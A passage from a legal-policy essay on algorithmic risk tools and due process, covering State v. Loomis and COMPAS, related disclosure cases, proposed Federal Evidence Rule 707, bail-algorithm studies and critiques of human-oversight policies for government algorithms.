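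The state's corrections department prepared a background report for the judge and attached the results of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The tool used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk, from one to ten, of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. He scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison.

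The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge said COMPAS had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community, and he ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* reports that Loomis received a multi-year prison term.

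Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS calculated a score or how much weight it gave to each fact. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three due process arguments. He said he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He also said he had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS described groups. Finally, he objected that the tool took gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

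The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that he could see the scores themselves and challenge their accuracy. The COMPAS report also listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (twelve), and he could check those answers.

The court had mixed evidence about whether COMPAS worked. A New York study had found its predictions satisfactory. In California, researchers had found no sound evidence in 2007 that it predicted reoffending, but a 2010 study there found it reliable, except for its violence scale. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

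Bradley agreed that letting the score determine the outcome would be a problem for the right to an individual sentence. COMPAS can label people a high risk for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence, because young, unemployed people who were first arrested at an early age often score that way. But Bradley expected judges to use their discretion, as corrections staff did. The corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases and encouraged them to override it when they did.

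The court reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women on average, a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both. It added that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender.

The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. A score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should also warn judges that:

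- Northpointe has used its trade secret to withhold how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not validated it locally, and someone must keep checking it as populations change.
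- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Problems with the ruling

Loomis could check the information COMPAS used about him but not how it weighed that information. If it had counted twelve arrests instead of eleven, he could have pointed out the error, but he had no way to show that it gave arrests too much weight, which is the kind of mistake that would affect thousands of people.

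The secrecy did the most harm to Loomis's argument about gender. He thought that COMPAS raised men's scores for being male, while the state thought that it assessed men and women alike and then compared each with others of the same gender. The court never found out who was right. It could still conclude that using gender made the tool more accurate, but that does not settle whether a state may rate a man as more dangerous for being male. Courts usually consider that question under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which Loomis did not invoke.

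Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court had refused without explanation. Abrahamson would have required a sentencing judge to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

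The warnings are a weak substitute for that knowledge. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about racial bias learns that a score of eight might be too high, but not whether it should be seven or three. Whether warnings change how judges use scores is a separate, empirical question.

The court also relied on the sentencing judge's assurance that Loomis would have received exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. John Villasenor and Virginia Foggo, writing for Brookings, find this paradoxical, because a secret score has no purpose if a court may use it only when the sentence would be the same without it, but a score that can affect the sentence raises the due process question again.

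Part of the answer is that the score could be useful in general even if it made no difference to Loomis. A doctor may order a second scan expecting it to confirm the diagnosis, but the scan is worth having because it might not. Similarly, a judge who was planning a prison sentence might have reconsidered if Loomis had scored low.

But this doesn't justify accepting the judge's word. A judge who is undecided between probation and prison may choose prison after seeing a high score, and later sincerely remember that everything pointed to prison. Loomis's own lawyer acknowledged that the other factors could support his sentence, so nothing outside the judge's memory could contradict the judge's account. When other judges offer the same assurance, the same challenge will usually fail.

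### False records, secret pages and untested tools

The U.S. Supreme Court was less trusting in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). A Pennsylvania judge read out a list of old charges to a man who had no lawyer, asked him whether he had hoped to play a stolen saxophone in the prison band, and gave him ten to twenty years. But a magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge, and courts had found Townsend not guilty on two of the others. The justices held that the sentence violated due process because it rested on "materially untrue" assumptions about his record. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that they could not assume the charges the judge emphasised had no influence on the sentence.

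The Wisconsin judge also emphasised Loomis's score, mentioning it twice while explaining why he ruled out probation. Unlike Townsend, who could prove the errors in his record, Loomis never showed that his score was wrong, in large part because of the secrecy he complained about.

In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a jury advised a life sentence for murder, but the judge imposed death, relying partly on a confidential section of a background report that neither side's lawyers had seen. Florida argued that confidentiality encouraged people to speak frankly to investigators and that judges could be trusted to use such information responsibly. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, found that the state had denied Gardner due process by sentencing him to death on the basis of information he had no opportunity to deny or explain.

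The Wisconsin court distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. Nobody hid from Loomis anything the judge knew, but neither of them knew how the software had produced the score, and having the same report did not make the score accurate. A stronger reason for distinguishing *Gardner* is that it was a death penalty case, where the U.S. Supreme Court demands more care. At ordinary sentencings, judges have long been free to consider information that a jury could not hear.

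A Kansas court applied the same principle to a probation case. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and officials rated him with a questionnaire called the LSI-R. They showed him a cover page with his general scores but refused to let him see the questions, his answers or the points for each. The judge then put him on closely supervised probation. The Kansas Court of Appeals threw out the sentence because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of information he had not seen. Loomis had already received his questions and answers, so the Kansas ruling would not have helped him get those. But Walls also asked for the points attached to each answer, which show a defendant how much each fact counts.

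*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned a lack of testing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the federal prison service was using five psychological and statistical tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. He had been raising this concern since 2000. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty by continuing to use the tools without investigating concerns it knew about.

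Ewert lost his constitutional claims partly because he could not show that the tools overstated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed. His statutory claim did not require him to show this. Once there was a serious reason to doubt the tools, the prison service had to do the research. This was better than the approach in *Loomis*, where the state had not validated COMPAS for its own population and the defendant bore the consequences. The prison service was in a better position to do the research because it had data on thousands of prisoners, while Ewert had only his own file.

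### Software that people can read

Software can be hard to test because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complicated to understand even when disclosed. These problems need different remedies. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* notes that the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that New Jersey judges see when they decide on bail, is simple enough to calculate by hand. COMPAS seems to be simple enough too. The main obstacle to testing tools like these is secrecy.

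Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, propose that judges use protective orders to let the defence examine a vendor's confidential material but forbid it to pass the material on. This would keep the vendor's trade secrets from its competitors. They would also require officials to save a copy of the software and its data each time it produces a score. Otherwise, a defendant who wins the right to test the software two years later may be given a different version from the one that scored him.

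The R Street Institute goes further and says governments should buy sentencing software only if its code, weights and anonymised training data are public. It expects this to cost more at first, because the government would in effect buy the software instead of renting it.

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that governments should choose models that are simple enough for people to follow in the first place. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, where Garrett teaches law. They reject the common belief that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand, and cite research in which readable models did as well as or better than opaque ones.

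Garrett and Rudin explain that criminal justice data contain many errors. A lawyer who can see that a model added points for an open warrant can discover that the warrant belonged to someone else. If the model is opaque, the error goes into the score and nobody notices. They would therefore require the government to justify any use of an opaque model in criminal cases.

Their best evidence that access matters comes from software that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its program. Concerns about accuracy came to light, and the program went out of use. A state judge later ruled that it had been wrong to rely on the program, and mentioned estimates that it was more than 50 percent likely to reach an incorrect conclusion when a sample held DNA from four or more people.

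Other courts have kept similar programs closed. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to let independent scientists review one because it "would not be possible to market" the program if it were available free. A protective order would largely have met that objection. New York's highest court accepted a program in 2022 even though its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies, and it required the defence to show a particular need for access. But a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure in 2021. Courts are now hearing the same argument about face searches.

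Garrett and Rudin's case is strongest for risk scores, which combine a few dozen facts from a person's record, and is harder to apply to images. A judge can follow a rule that adds two points for a missed court date, but nobody has a rule that short for recognising a face. The DNA example also supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs, because outside experts exposed the New York program once they had access to it, while a judge or juror still could not have read the code.

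Garrett has since extended the argument from criminal trials to due process generally. He reasons that the government owes people the same notice and hearing when it delegates a decision to software. In his view, a court applying the *Mathews* test should ask whether the government has a good enough reason to use software that is inadequately tested or that people cannot interpret. The more doubtful the software's reliability, the more opportunity people should have to contest it.

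### Systems that nobody can explain

Rane (2025), in *Position*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems whose behaviour even their creators cannot explain are "fundamentally incompatible" with due process. Due process entitles people to ask why the government decided against them and to contest the answer. With the scoring tools that Citron discussed, somebody knew the answer but did not reveal it. Rane argues that the developer of a large neural network could disclose everything and still not know why the network produced a particular output, so no disclosure rule can solve the problem.

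Rane's main example is a lawsuit in Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, on behalf of adults with developmental disabilities. The state had used a statistical tool to cut the budgets that paid for their care, and claimed that the details were a trade secret. The court rejected that claim. The lawsuit revealed that the designers had built the tool from only 733 records after discarding more than half of the data, and that the state had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. By the state's estimate, 15 percent of people would get too little. The court held that the state's notices violated due process because recipients could not tell from them why their budgets had fallen.

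The Idaho case illustrates Citron's point about cost well because it was a class action. The lawyers could spend heavily on one investigation and use the results for everyone whose budget the tool had set. The case supports Rane's own claim less well, because the tool ran in a spreadsheet and experts could see what was wrong with it once the state disclosed the details.

Rane thinks a regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results, could be acceptable if the government published its weights with a plain explanation, but a large language model that decided someone no longer qualified for disability benefits would not be acceptable. The claim of incompatibility is therefore about complex models, and it depends on the state of research into explaining them, which can change.

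Whether a person can contest a decision also depends on how officials use the model. Suppose a benefits agency's model, which nobody can explain, flags a claimant's file. If the notice tells her only that the model found her ineligible, she has nothing to contest, and Rane is right. But suppose an official reads the file, finds a bank statement showing income she did not declare, and cites the statement in the notice. She can reply that the money was a loan from her sister. She still does not know why the model flagged her file, which matters if it flags some groups more than others, but she can contest the reason for the decision.

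### Tested reliability and human reasons

Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that rules requiring disclosure would not work for advanced machine learning, because each system is a "black box" no matter how much the developer reveals. They also thought such rules would undermine trade secrets and competition. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a neural network would not help a public defender understand its decisions.

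But people can test a system without understanding it. The R Street Institute replies that someone with the training data and method could rebuild the model repeatedly to look for anomalies, or build simpler models to check for bias. Even less access would have settled the dispute about gender in *Loomis*. A defence expert with permission to run the program could have entered Loomis's answers twice, changing only "male" to "female", and compared the scores without seeing the code.

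A more serious objection to requiring explanations is that a defendant may be safer with an unexplained tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time than with a fully explained one that is wrong 15 percent of the time. Courts already accept drug dogs because of their training records. The objection is strong when someone independent has measured the tool's error rate in conditions like those of the case. It is much weaker when the vendor did the validation, or when the tool was validated on a different population, as in *Ewert*.

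Like the Contraband Detector's success rate, even a well-measured error rate does not show whether the tool is wrong about a particular defendant. To establish that, he needs to see what the tool relied on in his case or to have independent evidence, such as an alibi. He should have both the published error rate, which helps a judge decide how much weight the output generally deserves, and the inputs used in his case, which he can use to show that it is an exception.

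It can seem inconsistent to demand more of software than of people, whose decisions are also opaque. The Wisconsin court noted that judges had often relied on intuition, and officers on standard practice, to decide questions of treatment and supervision without tested facts. A defendant cannot cross-examine the judge about why she chose five years instead of four, and the last of the stockyards rulings forbids a court to probe the mind of the official who made a decision.

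Anyone with access to the software can run the same defendant's case through it a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, to learn what influences the result, which nobody can do with a judge. If a government defends software as more consistent and measurable than a judge, it needs to let people test it rather than keep it secret.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges have been trying to write a version of this view into the rules of evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert witness may testify only if the side calling the expert shows that the opinion probably rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who uses AI must meet that standard, but there is a gap when no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from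 testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports.

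Many commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Trial lawyers worried that it would make location data and surveillance footage harder to use. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts. Some feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this".

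In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it, but a judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

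The explanatory note to the draft takes a middle position on systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that such a system has not been shown to be reliable, but the side offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opposing side can get access to it. Rane's argument would rule out admitting unexplainable systems even on these conditions. The note has much in common with Garrett and Rudin's position, although they would require a better reason for using an opaque system at all.

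The committee heard from outside experts in Boston on October 15, 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

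Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, the rule would apply mainly at trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not govern grand juries, warrant applications, bail decisions or sentencing. They also do not bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases. The new rule would not have covered the warrant for Osorio's arrest or Loomis's sentence, even in a federal court.

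## The view that accuracy matters more than who decides

In 2011, researchers compared the fifteen busiest judges hearing disability benefit claims in one office of the Social Security Administration. The judges' approval rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, according to *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021). Every claimant had a hearing before an official with the power to decide. But unless the judges heard very different kinds of claim, a disabled person's income depended heavily on which judge took the case.

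These hearings look like a failure to anyone who thinks due process exists mainly to protect people from error and arbitrary treatment. If software could decide the same claims more accurately and consistently, insisting on a human judge would mean knowingly giving more people the wrong answer. Officials who overrode a more accurate tool would often do harm.

### Software under existing law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks American administrative law can already accommodate a government that automates many of its decisions. Suppose an inspector fines a food company for storing meat at too high a temperature. She has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but nobody expects her to explain how it works. Coglianese argues that an agency could justify software in much the same way, by describing its purpose and data and showing that it performs at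 least as well as the existing process.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that software should easily pass the *Mathews* test if it makes fewer errors and costs less than officials. They suggest that due process might eventually require agencies to use such software. But they would automate a task only if the agency can state its goal with mathematical precision and has plenty of data that represent the people affected.

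The thermometer comparison works best where someone can check the answer. People can settle a dispute about the meat with a second thermometer, but no instrument shows whether a person is too disabled to work.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq makes the fullest argument for this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). People design software and choose its data, so every automated decision involves people to some degree. A right to a human decision must therefore mean the narrower right to have a person review the result after the software has classified someone. Huq finds no general justification for that right.

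The Supreme Court has said that the function of legal process in fact-finding is to "minimize the risk of erroneous decisions", but it has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result. Even when the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, it accepts that juries will convict some innocent people. Huq concludes that the right question is how many mistakes the whole system makes.

The hardest case for Huq is one described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to show that everyone in her position should be able to appeal to a person.

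Huq replies that people whom the software has correctly refused will appeal too, and officials cannot reliably tell them apart from people it has wrongly refused. Wealthier and better-informed people may also be more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. Every successful appeal by someone who doesn't qualify uses money that could have gone to someone who does.

Appeals could increase the number of mistakes. Suppose software cuts off 1,000 people's benefits and is wrong about 50 of them. All 1,000 appeal to officials, who restore benefits to 30 of the 50 but also to 60 of the 950 who were rightly cut off. That leaves 20 of the original mistakes and adds 60 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 80.

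But a count of mistakes leaves out how bad each one is. The appeals kept 30 people from wrongly losing their income but led to 60 undeserved payments. They did more good than harm if a wrongful cut-off is more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment. The *Goldberg* decision rested on the harm of cutting off someone who qualifies, and criminal law similarly treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

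The result also depends on what the officials have to assess. They may be bad at judging whether a claimant is exaggerating an illness, but they can often check whether a record belongs to the right person. If they could restore benefits only when documents proved a record was wrong, they might help 20 of the 50 and wrongly pay 2 others, leaving 32 mistakes. Huq's argument is much stronger against open-ended second opinions than against appeals of this kind.

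Huq's main real-world example of harmful discretion is federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. By one estimate the differences doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive an extra six months in prison. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq also cites several studies in which officials' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

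The sentencing evidence shows that discretion made sentences less consistent, which doesn't necessarily mean less accurate. If the guidelines called for too much prison in some kinds of cases, judges who departed from them may have created disparity by giving some people fairer sentences. Huq acknowledges that nobody can say which disparities are unjustified without a view of what punishment is for.

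Huq also rejects the objection that software treats people as members of groups, at least when the task is prediction. Governments base seatbelt and vaccination rules on evidence about whole populations, so Huq sees no reason to forbid similar evidence in bail decisions. Deciding what someone has already done is different. If a screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone who has never looked at it can sensibly bet that it is blue, but would believe the same if it were not. Punishing people on that sort of evidence would not deter crime, because the evidence does not depend on what they did. A high risk score is therefore a poor reason to believe that a defendant committed a particular burglary, even if it predicts well whether he will miss court.

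### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, rather than a right to a human one. Someone in Taylor's position would be owed "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". At a minimum, the tool should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the details to later work.

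Huq would not use machines where there is too little data, where nothing measurable corresponds to what the government wants to know, or where the decision involves moral judgment. Software might therefore predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it could not decide what sentence he deserves.

In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent chance of reoffending should reoffend. Huq means something broader, but even the statistical requirement would be hard to enforce today. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that very few studies that test risk scores report calibration. A defendant would need data on thousands of other people to show that a tool was badly calibrated, so Huq's right would help defendants little without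 the access that Citron and others demand.

Calibration does not settle whether a tool treats groups fairly either. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 200 people respectively will be arrested again. It flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group are arrested again. The tool has wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who are not arrested again (40 percent), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10 percent). When groups have different rearrest rates, no realistic tool can equalise every measure of error. This helps to explain how critics of COMPAS could find it biased against Black defendants while its maker disputed the finding.

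Human judges face the same conflict between measures, and Huq regards it as a question of equality that returning to human decisions would not solve. Someone still has to choose which errors to equalise, and a vendor should not make that choice unnoticed.

### Testing an algorithm against New York's judges

Much of the evidence that software could do better than judges comes from bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on past cases to predict how defendants would behave if released, then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its predictions.

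The main difficulty is that nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. If researchers assume that he would have acted like released defendants of the same age with the same charge and record, they may underestimate how dangerous he was. The judge may have jailed him because of something missing from the data, such as a threat he made in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 700. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of defendants should be alike.

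The researchers can avoid guessing how jailed people would have behaved by starting with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose behaviour they know. The model would have jailed the 200 with the highest predicted risk, leaving 700. If 70 of those 700 missed court, compared with 90 of the 700 the strict judge released, the model made better choices at the same jailing rate.

This method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the data. The results depend more on these assumptions when the simulation releases more people than the judges did.

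In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, although the researchers also found reductions in violent crime.

The simulations also showed that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. The extra people that strict judges jailed came from every level of risk, not just the highest.

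In another test, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting defendants' behaviour, and it made better decisions than the judges did. Unlike the judges, the model never departed from their usual habits. If the judges' departures had mostly reflected useful information from the courtroom, the model would have done worse than they did. On balance, the judges seem to have been reacting to irrelevant details when they departed from their habits.

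Judges may also have aims that a model ignores. A judge who jails many people may be more worried about missed court dates than her colleagues are, which is a difference in values and not an error. The economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data to look for mistakes that a difference in values could not explain. For example, releasing one kind of defendant while jailing another kind who is less likely to miss court is hard to defend on any consistent view of the risks.

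According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Where those mistakes occurred, replacing the judges' decisions with those of an algorithm improved results. Replacing all the decisions had mixed results, depending on how bad one considers jailing people compared with missed court dates. These findings support intervening where there is evidence of error, but not automating all bail decisions.

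### Judges who already follow rules

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) examines about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether to release people on a promise to return to court or require them to pay first. The researchers, who include Garrett and Rudin, tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants.

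The researchers first set aside about 18 percent of the cases because no good decision tree predicted the magistrate's decision. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree then matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. Removing the cases that did not fit was bound to make the accuracy look high. For a typical magistrate, 85 percent of the remaining 82 percent is about 70 percent of all decisions.

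The magistrates followed different rules from one another. In similar cases, a single magistrate made the same decision about 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Some cases that looked similar in the data probably differed in ways not shown in the court records, but that would lower both figures, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

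Magistrates whose decisions are predictable may still have thought carefully, for example in concluding that defendants who ignored earlier bail conditions should not be released again. But in routine cases, discretion seems mostly to have made magistrates decide differently from one another. A defendant gains little from a judge's personal judgment if that judge applies one fixed rule and another judge applies a different one.

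The cases the researchers set aside give a better reason to keep discretion. They read a sample of 100 and traced every one to a mistake on a form, charges outside the county, or details the data lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. In two family assault cases with the same class of charge, the magistrates reached different results because one attack was much more serious. A rule that used only the recorded facts would have treated those two defendants alike.

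Manchanda and colleagues say that they do not want to replace judges and that people will always need a human to turn to when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual. Those cases are hard to identify in advance, since a defendant with a wrong record looks ordinary until somebody hears from him. Harris County partly addresses this problem by applying a fixed rule only in the defendant's favour. Under a court settlement, the county automatically releases most people accused of misdemeanours, and magistrates hold hearings in the more serious cases.

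### From simulations to courtrooms

The New York simulations assume that judges would follow the model. In practice, officials see a score and then decide for themselves, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that giving judges a score had no significant effect on how often their decisions turned out to be wrong. The simulations therefore show how much decisions could improve, but they don't show that a court buying a risk score will get those results.

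Whether software beats judges also depends on the software, and the model in the simulations was more sophisticated than the risk scores most courts use. A common measure of a tool's accuracy is the chance that it scores someone who reoffends higher than someone who does not. A coin toss would get 50 percent, and a review of six American pretrial tools found values between 64 and 73 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that in the Dane County data, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations produced more false alarms than judges did on their own.

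Many tools predict arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime because police never learn about many offences and make more arrests where they patrol more. A tool trained on arrests will partly predict where police go, and checking it against later arrests will not reveal the problem. Missed court dates avoid this problem because they do not depend on policing, although people can miss court because they fled or because they missed the bus.

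Judges' accuracy is even harder to measure at sentencing, because judges have to consider what the offender deserves as well as the risk he poses. A judge who imprisons a low-risk man for a serious assault has not made a prediction error. Later events cannot show whether a sentence was deserved, so researchers cannot use a simulation to count judges' mistakes as they can at bail.

### Being heard by someone who decides

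People who value reasons and participation can accept much of this evidence and still object. Telling Taylor that the system rarely makes mistakes doesn't explain why it refused her or give her a chance to correct the record. Her complaint about how the government treated her is separate from any complaint about its average performance.

Huq replies that human decisions often come without reasons, and that standing before an official who judges you in two minutes can be more humiliating than dealing with software. The comparison is fair for a crowded bail court, but it supports longer hearings as much as automation, and it doesn't show that people would rather have no hearing.

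Coglianese takes the objection more seriously, noting that the *Mathews* test gives almost no weight to listening and concern. Courts could recognise a right to human empathy rather than to a human decision, so that people could talk to someone even when software makes the decision. Agencies that save time through automation could use some of it for these conversations.

This proposal's weakness is that the listener may have no power to change anything. *Goldberg* required that welfare recipients be allowed to speak to the person deciding their case, and a sympathetic official who can only pass on the software's answer would not satisfy that rule. The official should at least be able to correct a wrong record and have the software run again. This would give people some of the participation Fuller described without letting officials override every result they dislike.

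### A fair comparison

Field experiments could settle much of the factual dispute. A court could randomly assign defendants to a judge alone, to a judge with a risk score, or to software with an appeal to a person. Researchers would count missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail for everyone in each group, including those who stayed in jail. Comparing whole groups avoids much of the problem of unobserved outcomes, because researchers don't need to know how a particular jailed person would have behaved if released.

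Letting software jail people to test it would be hard to justify. A safer trial would let the software release people but send everyone else to a judge, much as Harris County's rule does. Researchers should also record lost jobs and homes, and ask defendants whether they felt anyone had listened. Some research links being heard with obeying the law later, though other researchers have challenged that finding. If the link is real, a system without hearings could cause harms that the New York simulations could not include.

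Disability claims would need a different test because no later event reveals who qualified. Coglianese suggests running software on randomly selected cases that officials also decide, then having expert panels examine the cases where the software and the officials disagree. That would be much better than trusting the vendor, but the experts' opinions would serve as the correct answers. If the experts disagreed as much as the fifteen Social Security judges did, the test could not show whether the software was more accurate than the officials.

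## The view that institutions must check the system

Supporters of a fourth view place the main duty on institutions, because a magistrate cannot run the trials that would show whether software decides better than she does. She sees only her own cases, and she probably had no part in choosing the tool. They argue that before a court system, police department or legislature gives officials a tool, it should find out how well the tool works and whether those officials can correct it when it goes wrong.

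Most governments have relied on a simpler safeguard, which is to let agencies use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.

### Forty-one oversight policies

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Most were laws or bills, and the rest were official guidance and material about disputed risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare.

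Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the effects are serious. Fourteen others stress that officials keep their discretion. New Jersey's courts, for example, say that their bail tool does not replace the judge's discretion. The remaining seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". None defines the word, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh other information. This comes close to requiring authority, means and agency.

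Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. He found that rules against solely automated decisions have little effect in courts and police stations, where a person nearly always makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the rules by having someone click "approve".

Discretion did not help much either. People in the studies often rejected good advice and followed bad advice. Explanations sometimes made them trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In one study, people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

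Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own predictions.

That argument is strongest when the official and the software have the same information. Several of the experiments used simulated decisions, in which volunteers read a short description of a defendant. A magistrate can also telephone the defendant's employer, so she may catch mistakes that the volunteers could not.

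Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make bad tools acceptable. He thinks that if the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved. Instead it relied on judicial discretion to make up for the tool's faults. Austria's employment service similarly praised the objectivity of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

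### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane by hand. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

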